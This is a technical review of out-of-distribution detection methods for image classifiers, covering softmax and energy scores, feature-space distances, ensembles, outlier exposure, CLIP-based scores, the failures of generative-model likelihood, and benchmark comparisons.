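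Suppose two logits in this last region are 2α and α. The confidence is 73% at α = 1, 99.3% at α = 5 and 99.995% at α = 10. As α goes from 1 to 10, the energy falls from −2.3 to −20.0, so the input also looks more familiar by the energy score. Dividing the logits by a temperature of 1,000 only means that the input has to move 1,000 times as far to reach the same confidence.

The theorem shows that nothing in the structure of a ReLU network makes confidence fall as inputs get farther from the training data. However, it requires inputs that can grow without limit. Because pixel values have a fixed range, the result doesn't apply directly to images, as Hein and colleagues acknowledge. It doesn't show that an ordinary photograph of an unknown object will receive high confidence.

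Other classifiers do have that property. In a radial basis function (RBF) network, each logit is a weighted sum of bumps centred on the training examples x_l:

f_k(x) = Σ_l α_kl exp(−γ‖x − x_l‖²)

When an input is far from all the training examples, every bump is close to zero, so all the logits are too, and each of the K classes gets a probability near 1/K. Hein and colleagues calculated how far away the input must be for this to hold. With ten classes, γ = 1, and weights that differ by at most 10 in total between any two classes, every probability lies between 9% and 11% once the input is about 2.2 units from the nearest training example. They called obtaining such a guarantee for a class of neural networks a very important open problem.

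### Distance in feature space

A detector can also use the classifier's features, instead of its outputs, to measure how far an input is from the training data. High confidence only means that an input lies far from the boundary between classes. An image of an aeroplane may have features well on the dog side of that boundary but far from those of any dog.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, built their score on the Mahalanobis distance, which takes into account how much the features normally vary. They first average the features of the training examples in each class c, which gives a class mean μ_c. Then they compute a single covariance matrix Σ from the deviations of all examples from their own class means. It records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. For a new input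 with features f(x), the squared distance to class c is

D_c²(x) = (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)

and the score is the smallest of these distances over all classes.

Suppose a class has mean (0, 0) and two uncorrelated features with variances of 4 and 0.25. The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are both 2 units from the mean. The first feature has a standard deviation of 2, so a value of 2 is unremarkable, and the squared Mahalanobis distance of (2, 0) is 2²/4 = 1. The second has a standard deviation of 0.5, so (0, 2) is four standard deviations from the mean, and its squared distance is 2²/0.25 = 16.

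The method models the features of each class as a Gaussian cloud, with the same shape for every class. Lee and colleagues justify this by noting that if features follow such clouds, the class probabilities have exactly the form of a softmax classifier. But many other arrangements of features produce the same form, so a softmax classifier's features need not be Gaussian. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) applied a normality test to the features of a trained network and rejected the Gaussian assumption for each class. With thousands of examples, such a test also rejects normality over small departures that would hardly affect a detector, so the result doesn't show how much the assumption harms detection.

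Lee and colleagues added two refinements. They compute the distance at several layers of the network and combine the results with weights fitted on validation samples, and they shift each input slightly to bring it closer to the nearest class before scoring it. On a CIFAR-10 classifier tested with images of house numbers, softmax confidence had an FPR@95 of 68%, the plain distance 45%, and the refined distance 4%. Lee and colleagues also meant the score to detect adversarial inputs.

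Sun and colleagues avoid assuming any shape for the clouds. They store the features of every training image and measure how far a new input lies from its k-th nearest neighbour among them. They first divide each feature vector by its length, so that only its direction matters:

z = f(x) / ‖f(x)‖

r_k(x) = ‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖

Here z₍ₖ₎ is the k-th closest stored vector. If that vector lies at an angle of 10 degrees to z, the distance is 0.17, and at 60 degrees it is 1. The developer sets the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of ID inputs, which requires no OOD examples. Sun and colleagues used k = 50 for CIFAR-10 and k = 200 for CIFAR-100. With k = 1, a single unusual training image could make any input close to it seem familiar.

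This flexibility takes more memory. For CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, with 512 features per image, the detector stores 25.6 million numbers, whereas the Mahalanobis method needs only ten means and one matrix at each layer, or about 267,000 numbers. Speed is less of a problem because modern search software can find the neighbours in milliseconds, even among billions of images.

Both distances depend on features that the classifier learned for another purpose. Sun and colleagues found that the nearest-neighbour distance did poorly on the unnormalised features of a standard classifier. It did better after contrastive training, which pulls the features of images in the same class together and pushes those of different classes apart. If distinguishing foxes from dogs did not help lower the training loss, the two may have nearly the same features, and no distance between those features will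 separate them.

### Disagreement between several networks

An ensemble is a set of networks trained separately on the same task. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) made ensembles a standard way to estimate uncertainty. The networks usually have the same design and training data but start from different random weights. Training pushes them toward the same answers on the training data but not on other inputs, so they may disagree about unfamiliar ones.

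A developer can average the ensemble members' probabilities and use the confidence of the average as a score, or measure how much the members differ. *Interpretable Human-Label-Free Deep Learning for Real-Bogus Classification with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), which describes a classifier that separates real astronomical events from image artefacts, measures disagreement by the standard deviation of the members' probabilities. To show what each measure detects, the example below lists the probability of "dog" from five members of a cat-and-dog ensemble.

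| Photograph | Members' probabilities of "dog" | Average | Standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blurred animal | 0.60, 0.60, 0.60, 0.60, 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Aeroplane | 0.98, 0.96, 0.92, 0.08, 0.06 | 0.60 | 0.43 |

Every member is at least 92% confident about the aeroplane, so any one member's softmax confidence would suggest a familiar input. The average shows that something is wrong, but the standard deviation is needed to distinguish the aeroplane from a blurred animal that really could be either.

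The 2016 paper tested an ensemble on images of letters after training it on handwritten digits. The average prediction became more uncertain as the ensemble grew. The members agreed most about the letter I, which looks like a 1. This shows that the method can fail when members with the same training data and design all make the same mistake. Valdenegro-Toro's digit network had a similar weakness. It used a substitute for an ensemble that needs less computation, in which a single network makes several predictions with different units switched off at random. Its uncertainty was very low for some photographs of clothing.

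A full ensemble of five networks also takes five times as much computing to train and run as a single network, whereas the energy score needs only the logits that one classifier already produces.

### Training on outliers

If developers can retrain the classifier, they can teach it to be uncertain about inputs outside its classes. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, did this with a large auxiliary collection of outliers. For a classifier with K classes, they minimise

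average of −log p_y(x) over ID examples + λ × average of H(U; p(x′)) over outliers

The first term is the usual loss, where y is the correct class of x. The second compares the probabilities for an outlier x′ with the uniform distribution U, which gives every class 1/K:

H(U; p(x′)) = −(1/K) Σ_c log p_c(x′)

This term is smallest when the classifier spreads its probability evenly. With two classes, an outlier contributes 0.69 if the classifier gives each class 50%, and 2.31 if it gives them 99% and 1%. The constant λ sets the weight of this term relative to correct classification. Hendrycks and colleagues used 0.5 for images and 1 for text, values chosen so that accuracy on the original task hardly changed. After training, the detector still uses the maximum softmax probability as its score.

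The outliers used in training do not have to resemble the OOD inputs that appear later. For CIFAR-10, the outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a varied collection from the web, after images also found in the CIFAR datasets were removed. With thresholds that caught 95% of OOD inputs, the share of CIFAR-10 images wrongly flagged as OOD fell from 35% to 9.5%. A house-number classifier trained with ordinary photographs as outliers also became better at detecting emojis.

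It is less clear what kind of outliers to use. Hein and colleagues proposed a similar method at about the same time, but used artificial noise because it requires no guess about which objects will appear. They report that it lowered confidence on unrelated photographs too. Hendrycks and colleagues tried images distorted with noise and found that the classifier memorised the noise pattern and detected new OOD inputs no better than before. The results may differ because Hein and colleagues searched near each noise image for the version that received the highest confidence and trained on that one. When they left out this search, their classifier still gave high confidence to images close to the noise images.

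Liu and colleagues adapted the idea to energy. Their additional loss is

max(0, E(x) − m_in)² for an ID example x

max(0, m_out − E(x′))² for an outlier x′

With m_in = −23 and m_out = −5, an ID example incurs a penalty if its energy is above −23, and an outlier if its energy is below −5. (The paper prints the candidate values for the two margins the wrong way round. The loss only makes sense if m_in is the lower one.)

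*Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) proves that if this training succeeds completely, the energy changes linearly from m_out to m_in as the probability that an input came from the ID data rather than the outliers rises from 0 to 1. An input that is equally likely to have come from either gets an energy of −14. The detector is then a binary classifier that separates the ID data from one particular collection of outliers. It may generalise well if that collection is broad, but training doesn't determine how it will score an input that resembles neither the ID data nor the outliers.

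### Comparing an image with the names of classes

Much current work starts from a pretrained vision-language model instead of a classifier trained for one task. The usual choice is CLIP, which was trained on 400 million image-text pairs. Its image encoder and text encoder were trained to produce similar feature vectors for matching images and texts. A user can turn CLIP into a classifier by listing class names and putting each one in a sentence such as "this is a photo of a dog". CLIP then picks the class whose sentence vector has the highest cosine similarity to the image vector. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles.

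Ming, Cai and colleagues (2022), in *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations*, turned these similarities into a score called maximum concept matching (MCM). If sᵢ(x) is the similarity between image x and the i-th class name, the score is

MCM(x) = maxᵢ exp(sᵢ(x)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ(x)/τ)

where τ is again a temperature. This is softmax confidence with similarities in place of logits, and a low score marks an unfamiliar image. It requires no training images of the classes, which is why researchers call it zero-shot.

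MCM only uses the names of known classes. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models*, added names of things outside them. Their method, NegLabel, takes tens of thousands of nouns and adjectives from WordNet, a large dictionary database, and keeps the 10,000 that are least similar to the known class names. To judge a candidate, it ignores the closest 5% of class names, so that a few unusual ones don't distort the choice. The score is the share of the total that falls on the known names:

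NegLabel(x) = Σ_known exp(s(x)/τ) / (Σ_known exp(s(x)/τ) + Σ_outside exp(s(x)/τ))

The following example uses "cat" and "dog" as the known classes, "aeroplane" and "lawnmower" as the names outside them, and a temperature of 0.05. The similarities are made up but typical of CLIP, where matching pairs score around 0.3 and others around 0.1.

| Image | Cat | Dog | Aeroplane | Lawnmower | MCM | NegLabel |
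| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Photograph of a cat | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| Photograph of an aeroplane | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.73 | 0.09 |

MCM gives the aeroplane a fairly high score because it is somewhat closer to "dog" than to "cat". NegLabel's score drops sharply because one of its negative labels fits the image better. NegLabel also adds up the scores for all the known names. If CLIP matches a dog about equally well to "husky" and "malamute", the MCM score falls, but the NegLabel score stays high as long as both breeds are among the known names.

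Adding outside names raises the risk that a familiar image will match one by chance. Jiang and colleagues reduce this risk by splitting the names into groups, scoring the image with each group and averaging the scores. *Debiased Negative Mining Improves Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (2026) argues that such rules for choosing names don't correctly capture the relationships between meanings, and proposes a statistical correction. *NegAS* (2026), which applies the idea to locating objects within images, uses a language model to suggest names and keeps those least similar to the known classes.

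According to *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (Miyai, Yang and colleagues, 2024), two research groups found that prompts that simply negate known class names, such as "not a photo of a dog", fail to capture what makes an image OOD. Both groups instead learned negative prompts from a few images of the known classes. Another method, CLIPN, trains an additional text encoder to represent "no".

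No choice of class names or scoring formula suits every task. Ming and colleagues argue that softmax helps with CLIP, even though it hurts with ordinary classifiers, because OOD images tend to be about equally similar to all class names. De la Jara and colleagues tested this on seventeen ID datasets and found that whether softmax helps depends on the images. For ImageNet, which contains photographs in a thousand classes, how much the best match stands out from the others separates ID from OOD well. For a dataset of 200 bird species, the highest similarity on its own had an FPR@95 of 2%, while MCM, which discards how high the similarities are overall, had 23%. For satellite images and line drawings, even ID images match no name much better than the others, and MCM performed close to chance.

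NegLabel has a similar limitation. De la Jara and colleagues found that it chose almost the same words for every task, with about 90% overlap between ImageNet and the other collections they examined. With these words, NegLabel's FPR@95 was 13 points lower than MCM's on ImageNet but 38 points higher on handwritten digits.

Their remedy is to convert the original score, the level and the sharpness into percentiles among ID images and use the lowest of the three. An image at the 60th percentile for sharpness but the 2nd for level therefore gets a score of at most 2%. Unlike in an average, a strong result on one measure can't make up for a weak one on another. The conversion requires a sample of unlabelled ID images as well as the list of names.

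### What "out of distribution" means for a pretrained model

The cat-and-dog classifier never saw a fox in training, but CLIP's 400 million training images very probably include foxes, and few people know exactly what else they include. Ming and colleagues therefore define OOD by the task's classes rather than by the pretraining data. Miyai and colleagues define an image as OOD if it belongs to none of the classes the user names.

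Under this definition, a fox is OOD for the list "cat, dog" and becomes ID once someone adds "fox", although neither the image nor the model has changed. The score now measures how poorly the input fits a list of words, rather than how unfamiliar it is to the model. With the original list, the detector should flag the fox even if CLIP represents it very well. Conversely, a satellite image counts as ID if the user has listed the right type of land, even though such images are far from the photographs and captions that CLIP handles best.

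The definition also covers only semantic shift, as Yang and colleagues recommend for most classification. Miyai and colleagues describe a stricter test, full-spectrum OOD detection, in which the inputs include drawings and corrupted photographs of known classes, which the detector should accept.

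## Why is a model of the training data's density not enough?

Unlike these scores, a generative model can directly estimate how probable an input is under the training distribution. Developers fit a density p(x) to the training inputs, which requires no labels, and flag any input whose density is too low. Bishop's 1994 measure of novelty worked this way. Perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts the words, is the same kind of score for text.

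Glow, a model that many of the experiments below use, is a normalising flow. It uses an invertible network f to turn each image x into a vector of the same size, and assumes that these vectors follow a standard Gaussian distribution p_z. The density of the image is then

log p(x) = log p_z(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|

where the last term accounts for how much f stretches or compresses the space around x. PixelCNN, an autoregressive model, instead predicts each pixel from the pixels before it and adds up the log probabilities.

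### House numbers that seem more familiar than the training data

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained Glow on CIFAR-10, then used it to compute the density of photographs of house numbers from the SVHN dataset. They measured density in bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of values in the image, so a lower figure means a higher density.

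| Images | Bits per dimension |
| --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, training | 3.386 |
| CIFAR-10, test | 3.464 |
| SVHN house numbers | 2.389 |
| A single constant colour | 0.589 |

Each image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, so a gap of 1.075 bits per dimension makes a typical house number about 2³³⁰⁰ times as probable under the model as a typical CIFAR-10 test image. Two other kinds of generative model had the same problem, and averaging five Glow models did not help. Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) measured an AUROC of 0.095 for a version of PixelCNN on this pair of datasets in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. Reversing the score would raise that to 0.905 but fails on other pairs. For example, a Glow model trained on house numbers correctly gives CIFAR-10 the lower density.

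Nalisnick and colleagues attribute the effect to contrast. The two collections have similar average pixel values, but the pixels in the house-number images vary less around them. Suppose a model treats every pixel value as an independent draw from N(0, 1), and some new images have a variance of 0.25 instead of 1. Their pixel values lie closer to the centre, where the density is highest, so their average log-likelihood is 0.54 bits per dimension higher than that of the training data. The researchers confirmed that fading images towards grey raises their likelihood. Their mathematical argument is approximate and covers only flows that scale volume by the same factor everywhere, but the effect also occurs in other models.

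Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, argue that flows learn how neighbouring pixels relate, along with transformations that are not specific to the training images. Each pixel in a smooth image is easy to predict from its neighbours, whatever the image depicts.

### Typicality

A model may almost never produce the inputs to which it assigns the highest density. In a standard Gaussian with 3,072 dimensions, the log density at a distance r from the origin is a constant minus r²/2, so it is highest at the origin. But the squared distance of a random sample is the sum of 3,072 squared values that average 1 each, so the sample lies about √3072 ≈ 55.4 units from the origin, and 99.7% of samples lie between 53.3 and 57.5. The density at the origin is about 10⁶⁶⁷ times the density at 55.4 units, but the region near the origin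 has so little volume that samples almost never fall there. The region that contains nearly all the samples is called the typical set. The low-contrast images in the example above would lie about 28 units from the origin, much closer to it than the typical set.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, therefore flag inputs whose density is too high as well as those whose density is too low. For a batch of M inputs, they raise an alarm if

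|−(1/M) Σ log p(x_m) − H| > ε

where H is the average of −log p over the training data. They set ε by repeatedly drawing batches of the same size from validation data.

The test flagged 42% of batches of two house-number images and 100% of batches of ten, with false alarms on about 1% of CIFAR-10 batches. An ordinary t-test on the log densities did about as well, so the gain came from checking for densities that were too high as well as too low, rather than from the particular statistic. Judging a batch is also easier than judging a single input, which is what most monitors have to do.

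The test fails when out-of-distribution inputs have about the same density as in-distribution inputs. A Glow model trained on photographs of celebrities' faces gave CIFAR-10 images almost the same densities as new faces. With CIFAR-10 as the training data and CIFAR-100 as the out-of-distribution data, the test flagged only about 20% of batches of 150 images. The two datasets have no classes in common, so the paper's explanation, that CIFAR-10 is a subset of CIFAR-100, is wrong. A more likely reason is that their photographs have similar contrast and texture.

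### Dividing out the background

Ren and colleagues' remedy was to subtract the part of the log density that comes from uninformative background. They train a second model on copies of the training data in which they have replaced a random 10% to 20% of the values. This destroys most of the meaningful structure but keeps general statistics, such as how much of an image is black. The score is

LLR(x) = log p(x) − log p_background(x)

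and a low value marks an input as OOD.

A model trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing on black backgrounds, might receive a handwritten digit. Suppose this main model and a background model both give every black pixel a probability of 0.99. The main model gives each clothing pixel 0.5 and the background model gives it 0.25, while both give each digit pixel 0.25.

| Image | Black pixels | Other pixels | log p(x) | LLR(x) |
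| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shirt | 400 | 384 | −270 | 266 |
| Digit | 650 | 134 | −192 | 0 |

The digit has the higher density only because more of its image is black. Once the background's contribution cancels out, the shirt scores far higher. In the actual experiment, the AUROC rose from 0.089 to 0.994 for distinguishing clothing from digits, and from 0.095 to 0.931 for distinguishing CIFAR-10 from house numbers.

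Ren and colleagues also tested the method on bacterial DNA, with classes discovered before 2011 as ID and classes discovered after 2016 as OOD. The density of a sequence depended heavily on its share of the letters G and C. The ratio raised the AUROC from 0.626 to 0.755, which was better than every alternative they tried but far below the results for images. New bacteria are related to known ones, so this is a harder and more realistic test than telling shirts from digits. The researchers also chose the amount of noise using other OOD data, such as bacteria discovered between 2011 and 2016, which a developer may not have.

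### Is the density wrong, or only the model of it?

The typicality argument assumes that house numbers have a high density under the true distribution of CIFAR-10 images. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, reply that their density is more plausibly zero. Nobody would expect to find a house number in CIFAR-10, however many images its makers collected. On this view, a perfect model would give house numbers a density of zero, and the high densities come from errors in the fitted models.

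A small error can make OOD images more probable than ID images. In their example, the true distribution is uniform over a million images, and 10,000 other images are OOD. A model that wrongly assigns 1% of the probability to the OOD images gives each of them 0.000001, and each ID image 0.00000099. Every OOD image is then more probable than every ID image, although the model generates OOD images only 1% of the time. Its average log density on ID data is only 0.01 worse than a perfect model's, so the mistake would barely change the usual measure of quality. With 100 OOD images instead of 10,000, an error of 0.01% would be enough.

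Zhang and colleagues also find the choice of the typical set arbitrary. In a long series of flips of a coin that lands heads 75% of the time, the typical sequences have about 75% heads. A sequence of all heads is atypical but more probable than any typical sequence. Replacing one typical sequence with the all-heads sequence gives a set of the same size with slightly more total probability, so the typical set's small size and high probability can't be the reason for calling the all-heads sequence OOD. In their view, the typicality test works because it happens to correct a known error of the models, which give some OOD images too high a density.

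Zhang and colleagues also object that, if ID and OOD data overlap, a wrong model can detect OOD inputs better than the true one. They used a trained Glow model as the true distribution and fitted a second one to 40,000 of its samples. The second model was worse by construction, but it separated those samples from celebrities' faces with an AUROC of 0.98, against 0.96 for the true density. This result is strange, but it doesn't rule out overlap. The assumption that house numbers have zero density is untestable, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, and it is less convincing for near OOD inputs, such as a fox that could pass for a dog.

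### Why the ratio matters

A detector should rank inputs by the probability that they are OOD. If a share π of deployment inputs is OOD, Bayes' rule gives

p(OOD | x) = π p(x | OOD) / (π p(x | OOD) + (1 − π) p(x | ID))

The probability that an input x is out-of-distribution (OOD) rather than in-distribution (ID) rises with the ratio p(x | OOD) / p(x | ID). A generative model trained on ID data estimates only the denominator, which Li and colleagues write as p(x). They point out that, in general, a developer can learn nothing about the ratio from p(x) alone.

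Their simplest example has ID data from N(0, 1) and OOD data from N(2, 1), for which the ratio equals exp(2x − 2).

| x | ID density | OOD density | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −2 | 0.054 | 0.0001 | 0.002 |
| 0 | 0.399 | 0.054 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 0.242 | 0.242 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.054 | 0.399 | 7.4 |

Suppose in-distribution (ID) inputs follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs follow a Gaussian with mean 2 and variance 1. The ID density is the same at −2 and 2, but an input at −2 is almost certainly ID. Scoring by the true ID density ranks inputs by |x|. An OOD input lies farther from zero than an ID one with probability Φ(√2)² + (1 − Φ(√2))², where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian, so the AUROC is about 0.86. Scoring by x ranks inputs in the same order as the ratio of the OOD density to the ID density, and gives the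 best possible AUROC, Φ(√2), which is about 0.92.

A worse model of the ID data comes closer to this optimum than the true density does. If a developer wrongly fits N(−1, 1), low density mostly means large x, and the AUROC is again about 0.92. But if the OOD data came from N(−2, 1) instead, the wrong model would be no better than guessing, while the true density would still reach an AUROC of 0.86. The true density is therefore a reasonable choice when the developer doesn't know which side the OOD inputs will fall on. It gives the same ranking as the ratio if OOD inputs are spread evenly over the input space.

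The meaning of "evenly" depends on how the developer describes the inputs. Suppose one detector records the edge length x of a cubic box and another records its volume, x³. Changing coordinates with an invertible function f divides the density by |f′(x)|, which here is 3x².

| Box | Edge | ID density by edge | OOD density by edge | ID density by volume | OOD density by volume | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
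| A | 1.0 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 1 |

Box B has the lower ID density and seems less familiar when the boxes are measured by edge length, but box A does when they are measured by volume. The ratio of a box's ID density to its out-of-distribution density is the same under both measures, because switching from length to volume divides both densities by the same number.

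*Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) shows that under weak assumptions, an invertible change of coordinates can make any distribution uniform. Every input then has the same density, so neither a density threshold nor a typicality test can tell them apart. Zhang and colleagues answer that an input with zero density in one coordinate system has zero density in all of them. That is correct, but it helps only if the fitted model also gives such inputs zero or near-zero density.

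The choice of coordinates has a large effect on the density of real images. In *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models*, Dauncey, Holmes and colleagues (2024) converted twenty CIFAR-10 images from red, green and blue values to hue, saturation and brightness. This changed the density by 0.18 to 1.76 bits per dimension, depending on the image. That spread is wider than the gap of 1.075 between CIFAR-10 and the house numbers. They add that Ren and colleagues' ratio is still partly affected, because random replacement values that are uniform in one colour system are not uniform in another.

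Whether a point is typical also depends on how it is described. In the 3,072-dimensional Gaussian, the origin is atypical in its distance from the mean, which is zero, but typical in the average of its coordinates, which is also zero. The point (1, 1, …, 1) lies 55.4 units from the origin, as a typical sample does, but its coordinates average 1, which is 55 standard deviations from the expected value. Li and colleagues see no obvious reason to judge by distance rather than by the average.

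Zhang and colleagues prove that no single score beats guessing against every possible OOD distribution. For example, moving each sample from a two-dimensional standard Gaussian onto the line x₁ = x₂ without changing its distance from the origin does not change its density under the Gaussian, so neither density nor typicality can detect the move. But checking whether the two coordinates are equal would catch every moved sample.

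### Newer generative models

Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, produce far better pictures than Glow, but Dauncey and colleagues found that they have the same weakness. Their models ranked four datasets in much the same order of likelihood, whichever of the four they were trained on. Li and colleagues tested a Diffusion Transformer trained on ImageNet, using its error at removing noise as the score. It detected photographs of plants and animals from iNaturalist reasonably well, but failed badly on close-ups of textures because it could often reconstruct them accurately from noisy versions, despite never having trained on that collection.

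Li and colleagues also found that fitting the ID data better can make detection worse. They gradually replaced the measured covariance in the Gaussian model behind the Mahalanobis distance with the identity matrix. Detection of images from other classes steadily improved as the fit to ImageNet worsened. Among flows of different sizes trained on celebrities' faces, detection of CIFAR-10 images first improved as the likelihood rose, then declined as it rose further.

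Some models do rank the difficult pairs correctly. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) notes that certain energy-based models assign lower likelihood to the outliers in these pairs, but also presents evidence that the models' densities can be inaccurate there. Zhang and colleagues trained a version of PixelCNN to lower the density it assigns to OOD images and found that it could still assign high likelihood to in-distribution data. The same architecture can therefore represent a suitable model, but ordinary training doesn't produce it.

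Other methods keep the generative model but replace the score. *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* (2024) describes a form of typicality based on how steeply the log density changes with the input. This score has done well on several benchmarks. In the Gaussian example, the slope is zero at the origin and about 55 at a typical point, but it still depends on the choice of coordinates.

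Dauncey and colleagues avoid the density's dependence on the choice of coordinates by measuring how steeply the log density changes with the model's parameters. A change of coordinates adds a term to the log density that doesn't contain the parameters, so this gradient stays the same. They reason that training on an unfamiliar input would change the model's parameters much more than training on a familiar one, from which it has little left to learn. They compute the size of the gradient separately for each layer, because a few layers would otherwise dominate, and flag inputs with an unusual combination of sizes. This method beat the typicality test for most of the models and pairs of datasets they tried.

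Generative models can also help after another detector has flagged an input. *Generative Modeling for Interpretable Anomaly Detection in Medical Imaging* uses them to find the part of a scan that caused a liver-outlining model to fail. The paper describes feature-based detectors as accurate and efficient at detecting such failures, but those detectors don't show where in the image the problem lies. Comparing the scan with a generative model's reconstruction of it can show a doctor which region to look at.

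## How well do the detectors perform when tested?

Researchers test a detector on images they already know to be ID or OOD. They treat the test images from the classifier's own dataset as ID and take the OOD images from collections with other classes. The detector scores every image, and the researchers summarise the scores with a metric such as AUROC. The result depends heavily on which OOD images they choose. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) compared the set-ups of more than 100 recent papers and found no consistent choice of datasets, so readers often couldn't compare the published figures.

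### OpenOOD v1.5

OpenOOD v1.5 runs about 40 methods on the same data. Its largest test uses classifiers trained on ImageNet's thousand classes, with 45,000 ImageNet photographs as the ID images. The near group contains SSB-hard, which has 49,000 photographs from 980 other categories of a larger ImageNet collection, and NINCO, which has 5,879. The far group contains wildlife photographs from iNaturalist, close-ups of textures, and a varied collection called OpenImage-O. The benchmark reports the average AUROC over each group.

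For the smaller CIFAR datasets, Zhang and colleagues sorted the OOD collections into near and far groups by what the images show. For ImageNet, they sorted them by how hard detectors found each collection, so the near OOD images are harder to detect by construction. When collections are grouped by content, the near images can be easier to detect. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data, softmax confidence had an AUROC of 0.803 on the near group and 0.778 on the far group.

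The table gives the AUROC of ASH and several scores described earlier. ASH removes most of the activations in a late layer and simplifies the rest before the classifier computes its logits.

| Method | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Softmax confidence | 0.880 | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.852 |
| Energy | 0.876 | 0.912 | 0.759 | 0.895 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.842 | 0.897 | 0.554 | 0.743 |
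| Nearest neighbours | 0.906 | 0.930 | 0.711 | 0.902 |
| Outlier exposure | 0.948 | 0.960 | not tested | not tested |
| ASH | 0.753 | 0.785 | 0.782 | 0.957 |
| ASH, classifier trained with AugMix | not tested | not tested | 0.822 | 0.961 |

No method performs best on every dataset. ASH is the worst of these on CIFAR-10 and the best on ImageNet. As of October 2024, the highest near-OOD score on ImageNet was 0.822, from ASH on a classifier trained with AugMix, a technique that distorts and blends the training images. Softmax confidence, the 2016 baseline, scored only 0.06 lower than this combination on near-OOD images and 0.11 lower on far-OOD images.

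A detector with an AUROC of 0.822 can still miss most near OOD images. If the scores of ID and OOD images followed normal distributions of equal width, a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of ID images would catch about 37% of the near OOD images. With an AUROC of 0.961, a threshold with the same false alarm rate would catch about 80%.

In the full-spectrum setting, the ID test data also includes corrupted photographs, drawings and other renditions, and newly collected photographs of ImageNet's classes. Most methods lost more than ten points of near-OOD AUROC. Softmax confidence fell from 0.760 to 0.608, and the best combination reached only 0.697. Detectors that seem to detect new classes are therefore partly detecting changes in appearance.

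Larger pretrained models helped in some of these tests. CLIP, without training on ImageNet, did much better on far OOD images than an ImageNet-trained classifier of the same architecture, but the comparison on near OOD images was inconclusive. A classifier built on DINOv2, which learned image features without labels, beat the ordinary classifier in every comparison. The benchmark leaves out density models, which Zhang and colleagues consider generally less competitive and unproven at ImageNet's scale.

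### The same detector on different classifiers

A detector that uses a classifier's features and logits depends on how developers trained that classifier. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger tested this in *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) with 56 versions of the ResNet-50 network, all trained on ImageNet but with different techniques. They applied 21 detection methods to each version and measured AUROC on eight OOD datasets, including handwritten digits and artificial test images.

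Across all the combinations, classifier accuracy was almost uncorrelated with detection performance, although researchers had often assumed that more accurate classifiers give better detection. The Spearman correlation between accuracy and AUROC, which compares the two rankings on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no relationship, was 0.04. It was 0.38 up to the standard network's accuracy of 76.2% and −0.08 above that. Squaring these figures suggests that accuracy accounts for about 14% of the variation in rank below the standard level and under 1% above it. Most of the less accurate networks were trained to resist adversarial inputs, so even the 0.38 may reflect that kind of training more than accuracy.

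The average decline above 76.2% was tiny, but some methods declined much more than others. ReAct, which cuts off unusually high activations, and SCALE, which rescales them, did much worse on networks trained with newer techniques. These techniques often blend training images together, which narrows the range of the highest logits and makes ID and OOD images overlap more. The particular combination of network and detector explained 21% of the variation in AUROC, more than either one alone, and the kind of OOD data explained 34%.

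SCALE still had the best average rank, 5.15 out of 21, but its confidence interval overlapped that of GRAM, an older method with an average rank of 6.54. GRAM checks whether features at many layers vary together as they did on the training data, and its results changed little from network to network. In OpenOOD, it had one of the weakest near-OOD results on ImageNet, 0.617. Krumpl and colleagues used an implementation that follows the original method more closely, which may explain part of the gap.

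*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) compared 22 scores on four datasets of small images, varying the architecture and the training method together. It sorted the OOD collections into near, mid and far by their distance from the ID data in CLIP's feature space. On convolutional networks, the energy score and the highest logit did best on near OOD images, while scores based on the geometry of the features did better on more distant ones. On fine-tuned vision transformers, the best scores were often based on the error in reconstructing an image's features from a few main directions of variation.

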